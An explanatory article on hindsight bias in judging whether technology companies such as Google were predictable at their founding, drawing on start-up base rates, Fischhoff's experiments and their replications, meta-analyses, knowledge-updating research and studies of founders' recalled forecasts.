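# Hindsight bias in judging which technology companies were predictable at their founding

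## What does it mean to say that a company was predictable at its founding?

Hindsight bias, also called the "knew it all along" effect, is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it than one would have beforehand. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject. It gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the American presidency, and who after his November victory looks back and puts the August chance at 80% or more. It is easy to make the same mistake about the few technology companies that became some of the most valuable businesses in the world, because almost everyone who now describes their early days knows how they turned out.

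People often say of Google, "Anyone could see that search would be huge." This remark about the late 1990s doesn't specify what outcome was foreseeable, when, from what information, or by whom. "Huge" might mean that many people would use search engines, that search engines would make money, or that one company would take most of the market. Only the last bears on Google in particular. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, point out that Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated a crowded field when Google raised money in 1999, so someone who correctly predicted that search would be huge still had to choose among the search companies. "Anyone" could be a student who had tried the prototype, an investor who had met the founders, or a newspaper reader who had done neither.

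A company's predictability is the probability that it achieves a stated form of success, given the information a particular judge could have had on a stated date. This can be written as P(S | I), where S is the success and I is the information. Two people can reasonably assign different probabilities on the same date, because a founder knows things that an outsider doesn't.

The choice of outcome affects how predictable something appears. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) used one simple model to predict how widely each post in a month of Twitter data would spread, and varied only how they posed and scored the question. A researcher could call the predictions "extremely accurate" under one defensible set of choices, but would report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained under another that was equally defensible.

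### Likely, likelier than others, or worth the price

Even when people agree on the outcome and the date, they use "predictable" in three senses. They may mean that success was likely, that it was more likely than for comparable companies, or that the company was worth investing in at the asking price.

In ordinary speech, "likely" means a probability above one half. Being more likely to succeed than comparable companies is a much weaker condition. The reference class is the set of comparable companies, including those that failed, and the base rate is the share of that set that reaches a stated level of success. If the base rate is two in a hundred, and the evidence at a company's founding justifies an estimate of six in a hundred, then that company stood out from its peers but would still probably fail. It was worth backing only if the probability of success multiplied by the payoff exceeded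 the cost.

A company can be worth backing even when it is very unlikely to succeed. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, which is $10 less than the cost, so a sensible investor declines. If the project cost $90, the same investor should accept, although it would still fail 99 times in 100.

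They then add a cheap early trial to the $110 version. The trial has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the probability of success from 1% to 10%. The project would then have a net expected value of $890 (10% of $10,000, less the $110), so the trial is worth up to $89 beforehand. Venture capital firms, which use money raised from others to buy shares in young companies, work roughly this way. They pay for many early trials, abandon most of the companies, and put increasingly large sums into the few that do well.

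A company can be a good investment even if it is unlikely to succeed, as Google's early funding shows. The venture firm Sequoia Capital, one of Google's first large investors, put in $12.5 million in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times the cost. Ignoring the years of waiting, a one in 320 chance of that return would have been enough to break even on average, and a one in a hundred chance would have made the stake worth more than three times what Sequoia paid. This calculation uses some hindsight, since investors in 1999 also had to guess how large the return would be. Praise for Sequoia's decision, however well deserved, is therefore no evidence that Google's success was likely. Conversely, a company that everyone expects to succeed can cost so much that its buyers lose money.

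### How often start-ups succeed

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky et al., 2025), a test of language models, gives base rates for very large successes as background. It counts a company as a success if it was acquired or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million from investors. A company that starts with between $100,000 and $4 million and falls far short of this within eight years counts as a failure. By this measure, 1.9% of funded American start-ups succeed. The rate is 3.2% for Y Combinator, a programme that invests small sums in very young companies and coaches them, and 5.6% for the leading venture firms.

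The 5.6% is precision, the share of companies picked as winners that did win. The leading firms' picks were almost three times as likely to succeed as funded start-ups chosen at random, but about 94 in 100 still did not succeed.

"Wrong" here means only that a company missed the $500 million mark, and an investor can still profit from a company that misses it. Kerr and colleagues measured returns instead, for American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and that 6% produced about half of the gross returns. The two sets of figures have different rates because they cover different outcomes and different companies, but in both, a small minority of companies accounts for the successes that people remember.

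Chen and colleagues do not show how they calculated their rates, but the 1.9% looks like the right order of magnitude. They estimate that the population behind their data is about 45,000 start-ups, and they found 810 successful founders, which would be 1.8% if they had found nearly all of them. *Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures of 1.9% and 5.6%, but the two research groups overlap, so this is not independent support. A base rate taken from Mu and colleagues' data would be too high, because they label a company as failed only if it is still operating, which leaves out the companies that closed. Most of the companies in *VCBench* started between 2010 and 2018, so 1.9% is at best a rough guide to the prospects of a search engine in 1998 or a social network in 2004.

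The 5.6% figure is also hard to read as a measure of foresight because investors affect the result. They supply money and advice, and a famous backer makes it easier for a company to hire people and raise more. The *VCBench* definition counts raising more than $500 million as a success, so investors can partly bring about the outcome they are supposed to predict. Chen and colleagues add that venture firms choose from the deals that reach them, which are determined by reputation and competition. These advantages, rather than foresight, probably explain part of the gap between 1.9% and 5.6%.

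### Which day counts as the founding

A company's "founding" can mean the day it incorporated, the day it first took outside money, or, loosely, the period when it first grew fast. The evidence available at these moments is very different. For Google, one can reconstruct much of it from the *Form S-1* the company filed in April 2004, before selling shares to the public, and from a history page on its website in 2006. The financial figures below come from the filing, and the traffic figures come from the history page, which the company wrote when it already knew it had succeeded.

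| Date | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| First half of 1998 | A working search engine at Stanford University. The founders were trying to license it to other companies and had little interest in starting their own. |
| September 1998 (incorporation) | A staff of three in a rented garage, almost $1 million from first backers, and 10,000 searches a day. |
| June 1999 (first venture money) | A $25 million funding round. Traffic had passed 500,000 searches a day in February. Revenue for the whole of 1999 came to $220,000, with a loss of $6.1 million. |
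| End of 2000 | More than 100 million searches a day and two advertising programmes. Revenue for the year was $19.1 million, with a loss of $14.7 million. |
| End of 2001 | Annual revenue of $86.4 million and a first profit, of $7.0 million. |

Between the second row and the fourth, daily searches grew ten-thousandfold. Google's main source of revenue also changed. The company originally planned to license its search engine to other websites, and it introduced its first advertising programme only in early 2000, but by 2003 advertising brought in 95% of revenue. To predict the Google of 2003, a judge in September 1998 had to predict a business that the company had not yet entered, while a judge at the end of 2001 could read about that business in the company's accounts.

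Forecasting from early growth is legitimate and often useful. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) calls it "peeking": the forecaster watches the start of a process and then predicts the rest. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, but it can't help a studio choose which script to buy. Someone forecasting before the start has to argue that a company will succeed because it has certain properties, while a forecaster who peeks can say that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today". Peeking generally works much better, partly because early success tends to attract more success. Someone who spotted Google at the end of 2000 may have judged well, but they were answering a different and easier question than its first backers faced in 1998.

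People can easily misremember when they reached a judgement about a company. Roese and Vohs use the term "knowledge updating" for the way people fit new information into what they already know, and they describe how people also lose track of where each piece of information came from. A person who started using Google in 2001, when it was plainly the best search engine and already profitable, may later remember having known "from the beginning" that it would succeed. The judgement was perhaps correct, but the person made it later than they remember. Roese and Vohs give a medical parallel in which a doctor, looking at a recent X-ray with an unmistakable tumour, testifies that a colleague should have seen the tumour in an older X-ray that looks clean to the naked eye. Using the new X-ray to treat the patient is ordinary learning, but using it to judge the colleague is an error.

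### Three biases in one invented company

Suppose that in 2010 two former dockworkers start a company called Quayside, which sells scheduling software to small ports. An investor writes down a 3% chance that it will ever sell for more than $500 million, but still thinks the shares are cheap and buys some. In 2019 a shipping group buys Quayside for $800 million.

After hearing about the sale, a journalist looks over the company's early history and decides that its chances in 2010 must have been around 30%. This mistake about the probability is hindsight bias.

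The investor's business partner has read the original note and accepts that 3% was a fair estimate. She still calls the purchase brilliant, and she would have called it reckless if Quayside had closed. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the investor knew at the time.

A student reads about Quayside and four other successful companies whose founders had done the manual work that their software organises, and concludes that such founders have an advantage. He has not looked for failed companies whose founders had the same experience. This is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out the failures.

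The journalist's mistake and the partner's often occur together, but Baron and Hershey (1988) separated them in an experiment. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, they observed that learning an outcome can change how probable people think it was, which affects their judgment of the decision, or it can change that judgment directly. To isolate the direct effect, they told their subjects the probabilities. In one case a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, and 8% of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), subjects gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. The subjects were only 20 students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with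 692 participants, also found that outcomes affect how people judge decisions.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If nobody knows what the investor in Quayside knew, the sale is a weak reason to suspect that she had good information. It stops being a reason once we can read her note.

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people saw successful firms whose founders had all graduated from college, or had all dropped out, and then bet on a new firm. The examples gave participants false beliefs about success. *Do success stories cause false beliefs about success*, a University of Pennsylvania news article about the work, explains that success stories can support almost any theory because a writer with enough successful companies to choose from can find several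 that share nearly any trait, without counting the failures that also share it.

### Why one success cannot refute a low probability

Google's success does not show that a 2% estimate of its chances was wrong, because events with a probability of 2% happen about one time in fifty. If a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred unrelated start-ups a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds. A critic can then cite that company as proof of the forecaster's blindness. In a population of 45,000 start-ups with a 1.9% base rate of success, there would be roughly 850 such companies to cite.

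A company's success is evidence about who judged it better only if the company was chosen before the outcome was known. If one judge had given such a company a 2% chance of success and another 20%, its success would favour the second judge by ten to one. But nobody chose Google in advance as the test case. People discuss it because it succeeded, so its success can't show which judge was right. Martin and colleagues make the general point that isolated predictions, especially ones picked out after the event, cannot reliably show how accurate a forecaster is.

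Better information would not necessarily have pushed the figure close to 100% either. Martin and colleagues compare predicting a die roll with predicting a comet's return, where better methods bring the forecast ever closer to certainty. Even a perfect forecaster can give a six only a one-in-six chance, and will look wrong whenever it comes up. They place most business activity somewhere between pure skill and pure luck, so even the best possible forecast for a new company may be a modest percentage. To show that 2% was too low for Google, a critic would have to look at the other companies that deserved 2% on the same evidence and count how many succeeded.

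## How much does knowing the outcome change what people think was foreseeable?

To test how knowing an outcome changes people's judgments, psychologists use events that most people have never heard of. They give several groups the same evidence, tell each group a different ending, and compare their answers with those of people who heard no ending. Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the first such experiments and published them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He suspected that past events come to look more inevitable than they were, which he called "creeping determinism", and that people don't notice this tendency in themselves.

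### One war, four endings

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to do well. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains, their troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold, and all but one of the commanders had minor defeats.

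Twenty students read only this passage. Four more groups of twenty read it with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended, which was different for each group. The British won, so three of the endings were false, but Fischhoff had picked an obscure war so that the students wouldn't know. Everyone then divided 100% probability among the four outcomes "in the light of the information appearing in the passage".

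| Outcome | Average estimate from readers who saw no ending | Average estimate from readers who saw this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to the readers who believed it had happened. This was true even of the three that hadn't happened, so the same few sentences could apparently support any of the endings.

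Fischhoff ran the experiment six times: twice with this war, twice with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and once with each of two psychotherapy patients. That gave him 24 comparisons between students who had heard a particular ending and students who had heard none. In all 24, those who had heard the ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The difference was largest for British victory, at 23.4 points, so that example is not typical. Only 2.1% of the students who had heard an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

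Hearing that an ending had happened raised its judged probability most, in relative terms, when the ending was unlikely. Fischhoff measured this with odds, the probability that an outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Hearing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its odds on average, with a range of 1.2 to 3.5 times. In one of the Atlanta experiments, students who had heard no ending gave one outcome an 11.2% chance and another 43.8%. Each rose among students who believed it had happened, the first to 30.6%, which multiplies its odds by 3.5, and the second to 50.8%, a factor of 1.3. This pattern matters for famous technology companies because so few companies succeed on their scale.

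The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Fischhoff divided the passage into twelve pieces and asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each had been to the outcome. In one piece, the British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who had seen no ending rated this detail 4.28 on average. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, presumably because they read it as the lesson that led to victory, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. But some details seemed relevant to readers whatever the ending, such as the British governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas "once and for all".

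### Trying to answer without the ending

A student who put the chance of a British victory at 57% might have known that the ending had influenced her. To find out, Fischhoff gave 80 other students all four cases, each with an ending, and asked them to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. If they could undo the ending's influence, their estimates should have matched those of the students who had heard no ending.

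On average, the students still gave the reported ending 9.2 points too much. This is only slightly less than 10.8, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The students also misjudged what they would have found relevant. Those who had read of a British victory thought they would have noticed the importance of the sharp reverses even without knowing the outcome.

The results were less uniform than in the first experiment. The probability assigned to the reported ending rose in 13 of 16 comparisons, and two of the three exceptions came from the Gurkha war. The figure for British victory hardly moved, from 29.4% to 29.8%. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people. The Gurkha war had produced the most dramatic result in his first experiment but showed almost no effect in his second, so his conclusion rests on the pattern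 across all the cases.

Fischhoff then asked 94 more students to guess how other students, who hadn't known the ending, had answered. Guessers who had been told an ending thought the uninformed students had given it a probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than guessers who hadn't been told one. For British victory, the guesses averaged 39.4% among students told that the British had won and 26.4% among those told no ending. The students who knew an ending seem to have imagined what they themselves would have said, and so attributed their own hindsight to the other students. Someone who asks today how an investor in 1999 could have turned down a company that became famous is in the same position as the guessers who had been told an ending.

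### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

None of these students had made a forecast beforehand, so Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth ran a study with real forecasts. In early 1972, just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao, visiting Lenin's tomb, or announcing that the trips had been a success. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their original estimates and to say which events had happened.

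When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, and when they believed it hadn't happened, they remembered giving it a lower one. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe people who had thought a meeting with Mao was unlikely but later remembered thinking it was likely.

The study also found that people remembered hardly any of their errors. Many events they had originally called extremely unlikely or impossible took place, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely did.

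The memory design compares what a person recalls predicting with what the same person recorded earlier. Fischhoff's experiments with the Gurkha war used the hypothetical design, in which people imagine what they, or others, would have said if they hadn't known the outcome. The memory design gives more direct evidence of error because it uses a dated record, and researchers can use it to check founders' memories of their own forecasts. The hypothetical design relies on the people told the outcome being similar to those not told. But it also works without an earlier record, and most people who now say they could have predicted Google's success didn't write down a forecast in 1998.

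### Do the results replicate?

FORRT, a project that tracks attempts to repeat published studies, lists one success and two failures for the experiments in Fischhoff's 1975 paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*.

We can compare them using d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around the average. If d is zero, knowing the outcome makes no difference to the average estimate. If d is 0.60 and the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of the people who don't.

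In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the experiment in which students tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Across 890 participants, they found an average d of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgements about the future, which FORRT also counts as a success, with 608 participants and a d of 0.40.

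Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated the same "as if you didn't know" experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got a d of 0.12, which means the average informed person would score higher than only about 55% of the uninformed. Their 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 may contain a misprint, because it isn't roughly centred on the estimate, as an interval for d should be. Pinto (2024) also found no significant difference.

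Small samples don't easily explain this disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided their 431 participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff did in his first experiment, each group had about 86 people. A comparison of two groups that size would detect a true d of 0.60 about 97% of the time, and a true d of 0.39 roughly 72% of the time. So if the effect in Brazil had been as large as the one Chen, Kwan and colleagues found, the study would almost certainly have shown it. Fischhoff's groups had only 20 people each, so a single comparison would detect a d of 0.60 a little less than half the time, which is another reason to look at his cases together.

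The two failures may also be less independent than they look. Both combined Fischhoff's experiment with a study of depressive symptoms, which is unusual and suggests the projects were related. I would therefore not count them as two separate results against one. The success came from the larger sample, and the Brazilian team's pooled estimate, though small, is in the same direction. The effect probably exists in this design but varies a good deal between populations or versions of the materials. These results concern only the hypothetical design, so they don't affect the evidence from people's own recorded forecasts.

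### The average over many experiments

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined the results of 122 studies in a meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*, and found an overall effect of r = .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average d of .39, with a 95% confidence interval of .36 to .42.

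The two figures are on different scales, which is why the second looks more than twice as large as the first. The measure r is a correlation, here between whether people knew the outcome and how high an estimate they gave. It runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation. Its square gives the share of the variation in estimates that goes with knowing the outcome, which for .17 is about 3%. With two groups of equal size, an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the two meta-analyses agree fairly closely.

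The size of the shift in percentage points depends on how much people's estimates differ to begin with. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of .39 means a shift of about 8 points, which is close to Fischhoff's averages.

An average this size can matter a lot or very little. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the share of people who might decide differently because of the bias ranged from zero to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. A shift of 8 points makes no difference to an investor who would have refused a company anyway, but it could easily change a jury's decision about whether an accident was foreseeable.

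The overall average may also be too high for judgements about companies. Both meta-analyses found especially large effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like the story of a start-up. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, and a company's success is usually a good outcome for the person telling the story.

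Suppose the evidence at a company's founding justified a 2% chance of success. Doubling the odds would raise this to just under 4%, and multiplying them by 3.5, the largest factor Fischhoff observed, would raise it to about 7%. This goes beyond his data, since none of his outcomes started below 6.3%. Still, someone who thought a company had a 7% chance wouldn't say that "anyone could see it". Perhaps years of hearing about Google affect people far more than one sentence in a questionnaire does. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Wood (1978) in which people showed more hindsight bias after receiving the correct answer three times than after receiving it once. Or perhaps people who call Google's success obvious are also making other mistakes, such as forgetting the search companies that failed.

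In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that researchers have found the bias in many different experimental and real settings, and have blamed it for problems in medicine, law, safety engineering and patent evaluation. Patent evaluation is the closest of these to judging start-ups, because an examiner who already understands an invention has to decide whether it would have been obvious beforehand. Fischhoff also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked earlier might reduce it.

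### "I said it", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

So far hindsight bias has appeared as a single number, but people can be wrong about the past in several ways. Roese and Vohs separate three components:

- **Distorted memory** ("I said it would happen"). A person misremembers an earlier judgement. Someone who gave Google a 10% chance in an email recalls having given it 40%.
- **Felt inevitability** ("It had to happen"). A person believes that the facts of the time left little room for another outcome. Researchers measure this by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible".
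- **Felt foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen"). A person believes that they themselves could have seen the outcome coming.

People can believe that an outcome was inevitable without believing that they foresaw it or misremembering what they predicted. Someone might think that Google was bound to win because its search results were so much better, and still admit that they had no idea of this in 1998 because they had never tried it. Another person might remember an old forecast perfectly and insist that it was foolish because the outcome was inevitable. An old email would correct a distorted memory of a forecast, but it would not show that Google could have failed.

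The experiments also tested different components of hindsight bias. The experiment on Nixon's trips provided evidence of distorted memory. Fischhoff's first experiment was closer to a test of felt inevitability, because he asked people how likely the outcomes had been. He came closer to testing felt foreseeability when he asked people what they would have thought without knowing the outcome. A result for one component therefore may not hold for the others.

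Roese and Vohs arrange the components of hindsight bias in levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and suggest that a belief at a higher level affects those below it. A person convinced that she knew Google would win will also tend to think it had to win. Experiments by Nestler and colleagues (2010) support the idea that the components are partly separate, but Roese and Vohs describe the evidence for their arrangement as sparse.

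### Why an ending has this effect

Fischhoff's explanation was that when people learn how something ended, they immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event and try to make sense of the whole. This takes so little effort that they don't notice their view of the earlier facts has changed, and afterwards they can't return to their original view. Later researchers have broken this process into parts.

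**Selective recall.** Knowing an outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which Louie (2005) told some people that a company's shares had risen and others that they had fallen, then recorded their thoughts about the stock, which mostly matched the outcome they had heard. If people then judge how predictable the result was by counting the reasons they can think of, the count will favor that outcome. Fischhoff noticed that students who knew an ending said they relied less on the passage and more on outside knowledge, perhaps because knowing what happened helped them see where to look for reasons.

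People also make sense of an outcome by building a causal story about it. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias. They draw on Dawes (1993), who argued that people understand that the present could lead to many futures, but when they look back they focus on the one outcome that occurred and attribute it to one or a few causes. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

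If stories matter, an outcome without a good explanation should produce less hindsight bias. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yopchick and Kim (2012) tested this with a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some participants learned that the Hutu had won, along with a fact that could explain it, such as superior troop discipline. They overestimated how likely a Hutu victory would have seemed to someone who didn't know the result. Participants who instead got an irrelevant fact, such as that the Hutu had begun by marching west, showed no bias. When participants learned that the Tutsi had won despite the Hutu's better discipline, the bias reversed, and they thought an uninformed person would have expected the Hutu to win. So a surprising success looks obvious only once people have found an explanation that satisfies them, and writers have had many years to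 find explanations for Google's success.

People often estimate a number by anchoring on one they already have in mind and adjusting it, usually by too little. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres tall, learns that it is 324, and later tries to reconstruct her guess. She starts from 324, moves down, and stops at 200. Fischhoff suggested that people judging how likely an event was may start from 100%, because it did happen, and then look for reasons to lower that figure.

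Once people can explain an outcome, it feels easy to understand, and they may take this as a sign that it was easy to predict. But how easy an outcome is to understand afterwards is a poor guide to how predictable it was. For example, a detective story can make complete sense at the end to a reader who suspected the wrong person throughout.

Motives probably also contribute. People are flattered to think they knew all along, and they like to see the world as orderly. Motives can also reduce the bias, since someone who has lost money has a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen the loss. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from the pattern of results that the main cause may be thinking processes rather than motives.

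Researchers still disagree about how automatic hindsight bias is. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed the bias while keeping a two-digit number in mind, but not an eight-digit one. This suggests that absorbing an outcome takes some effort, contrary to Fischhoff's view. However, participants had to remember the number both when they learned the answer and when they tried to recall their own earlier answer, so the load could have interfered at either point.

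### Isn't this just learning?

A serious objection to calling any of this a bias is that an outcome is information, and sensible people change their minds when they learn something new. Someone who learns that the British won has learned something about British armies and mountain warfare, and perhaps should assign a British victory a probability above 33.8%.

Fischhoff raised this objection himself. He imagined a judge who already knows of four wars indistinguishable from the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. Before hearing about the fifth war, the judge puts the chance of a Gurkha victory at 50%. After learning that the Gurkhas won again, he can reasonably raise his estimate, to about 60% if he simply goes by three wins in five. He can also reasonably conclude that the heat and cold mattered more than he had thought.

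Fischhoff's first experiment can't prove an error by itself because, as he conceded, nobody can say for certain what the right probability was for an event that happened only once. A student who moved from 34% to 57% may have overreacted, but there is no correct number to compare her estimate with.

The later experiments avoid this difficulty because they ask people what they would have said without knowing the ending. That question has an answer, at least on average, and Fischhoff could estimate it from similar students who hadn't heard the ending. The judge in Fischhoff's example can raise his estimate to 60% for the sixth war, but his estimate before the fifth was still 50%. In the notation used earlier for companies, learning an outcome adds to the information I, which can change the probability of success for the next company, but it doesn't change P(S | I) for the old company given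 the old information.

One outcome usually justifies only a small change, even in estimates for the next case. Fischhoff's judge moved his estimate by ten points because he had only four earlier wars to go on. Start-ups have a much larger set of comparable cases. If 19 of 1,000 comparable companies had succeeded and another company, chosen in advance, then did too, the base rate would rise from 1.9% to about 2.0%. People might still learn something important from a single success, such as that advertising could pay for a free search engine, but someone judging the company in 1998 couldn't have used that lesson.

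Research suggests that hindsight bias and learning come from the same process. Suppose you guess that a jam doughnut contains 15 grams of sugar, read that it contains 29, and later remember having guessed 25. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed in *A By-product of Knowledge Updating* that people often can't retrieve their old guess, so they make a new one from what they now know. If so, the memory error is a side effect of learning the correct figure.

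Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, tested this idea with the populations of countries. After people made estimates and saw the true figures, they remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They also became better at estimating the populations of countries whose figures they hadn't seen, so they had learned something general. In a second experiment, some participants saw true figures only for other countries, but their memories of their own estimates still shifted.

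*Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) replicated the finding. The paper also forms part of Kreis's dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (2025). The researchers analysed the answers of 300 people who estimated the sugar in 32 foods, saw one of four kinds of material, then recalled their estimates and judged 32 new foods. The table shows how much closer to the truth the later answers were than the original estimates.

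| Material shown after the first estimates | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| True sugar content of the same foods | 2.9 g closer | 6.6 g closer |
| True sugar content of other foods | 2.3 g closer | 3.7 g closer |
| The same numbers as in the first row, labelled as longitudes of European cities | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| An unrelated text | No reliable change | No reliable change |

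The researchers excluded answers that people had recalled exactly, which made up between 33% and 40% of the total, so the figures describe only imperfect memories. Participants given the city longitudes saw the same numbers that shifted other people's memories, but they couldn't use them to learn about food, and their memories did not shift. This counts against the simplest version of anchoring. Kreis and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring might matter more if people saw each number immediately before recalling the matching estimate.

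Recalled estimates also moved less than estimates for new foods. If people had simply made fresh guesses from their new knowledge, the two should have moved by about the same amount. Recalled estimates may have moved less because people retained faint traces of their original guesses or were aware that those guesses had been poor.

Kreis and colleagues conclude that hindsight bias reflects useful learning rather than a cognitive error. I think they are right about the cause, but useful learning can still produce an error. The person who remembers guessing 25 grams knows more about doughnuts than she did, but she is wrong about what she guessed. Sugar content is also simpler to judge than a company's future, because she could have looked up the doughnut's 29 grams before guessing, whereas nobody could look up in 1998 what Google would become.

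Kreis makes a similar distinction in her dissertation. She argues that hindsight bias need not interfere with learning new facts and applying them, but may do harm when people have to recognise how uncertain they were or compare their first judgement with the result. An investor who wants to know whether she is good at picking companies has to make that comparison. If she remembers her 5% forecasts as 30% whenever the company succeeded, she will find few surprises in her record and little reason to change how she chooses.

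## Do founders and investors remember their own forecasts correctly?

To check a founder's memory of a forecast, a researcher needs a dated record of it made before the outcome was known. The Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, an American survey, provides such records. Its interviewers telephoned about 60,000 people at random to find those who were starting a business, then called the founders back over the following years. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, used the survey to study 198 people who gave up on starting their business. They compared the chance of success each person stated during the attempt with the chance that person later remembered stating.

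### Founders who gave up

In the first interview, founders gave the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that their business would be operating in five years. If a founder later reported abandoning the business and no partner had got it running, the interviewer asked what its chances of becoming an operating business had been at the start. The interviewer also asked what chance the founder would now give a similar start-up.

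| | Average | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance stated during the attempt | 77.3% | 80% | 60% to 100% |
| Chance recalled after giving up | 58.8% | 50% | 50% to 80% |
| Chance now given to a similar start-up | 61.3% | 50% | 50% to 80% |

On average, founders remembered their forecasts as 18.5 percentage points lower than they had been. At least a quarter had originally put the chance at 100%.

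Individual memories were less accurate than this average suggests. Some founders remembered being more confident than they had been, which partly cancels out the errors of those who remembered being less confident. The average error, ignoring direction, was 30.4 points. The correlation between the stated and recalled figures was only 0.15, so a founder's original figure barely predicted the one they remembered.

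The chances founders recalled were slightly more closely related to their beliefs at the later interview than to their original forecasts. The spreads that Cassar and Craig report imply a correlation of about 0.29 between the recalled chance and the chance founders now gave a similar start-up. The two averages are also close. This fits the idea that people who can't remember an old estimate make a new one from what they now know, although founders answered both questions after giving up and may have tried to be consistent.

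Founders who owned another business or were self-employed misremembered about as much as the rest. Neither age nor the time between interviews, which averaged 33 months and was never less than 11, made a reliable difference. The shift was about 16 points smaller among founders with postgraduate education than among those who hadn't been to college, but only about 30 founders were in the postgraduate group. All these characteristics together explained less than 8% of the variation.

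### How much of the shift is hindsight bias?

The first question was about whether the business would be operating in five years, and the second was about whether it would become an operating business at all. The second outcome is at least as likely, because the first requires it. A founder with a perfect memory should therefore have given the same figure or a higher one the second time, so the true shift could be larger than 18.5 points. But some founders may have taken the launch for granted in the first interview and answered only whether the business would last, in which case their two answers would not be comparable.

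The questions also referred to different dates, because the first interview took place when the attempt was already under way and the later question was about its beginning. Cassar and Craig acknowledge this and argue that it makes hindsight bias harder to detect. That is true if founders had lost confidence by the first interview. But a founder who had gained confidence by then, perhaps after finding a first customer, would look biased for correctly remembering more modest hopes at the beginning.

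A more serious problem is that the recall question went only to people who had quit. Founders who have forgotten their original estimate may guess 50%, and at least a quarter of the recalled answers were exactly 50%. Because the original answers averaged 77%, such guesses lower the average whatever happened to the business. If about two-thirds of founders had guessed 50% and the rest had remembered perfectly, the average would have fallen by the same 18.5 points without any hindsight bias. The real answers were more scattered, but guessing probably accounts for part of the shift.

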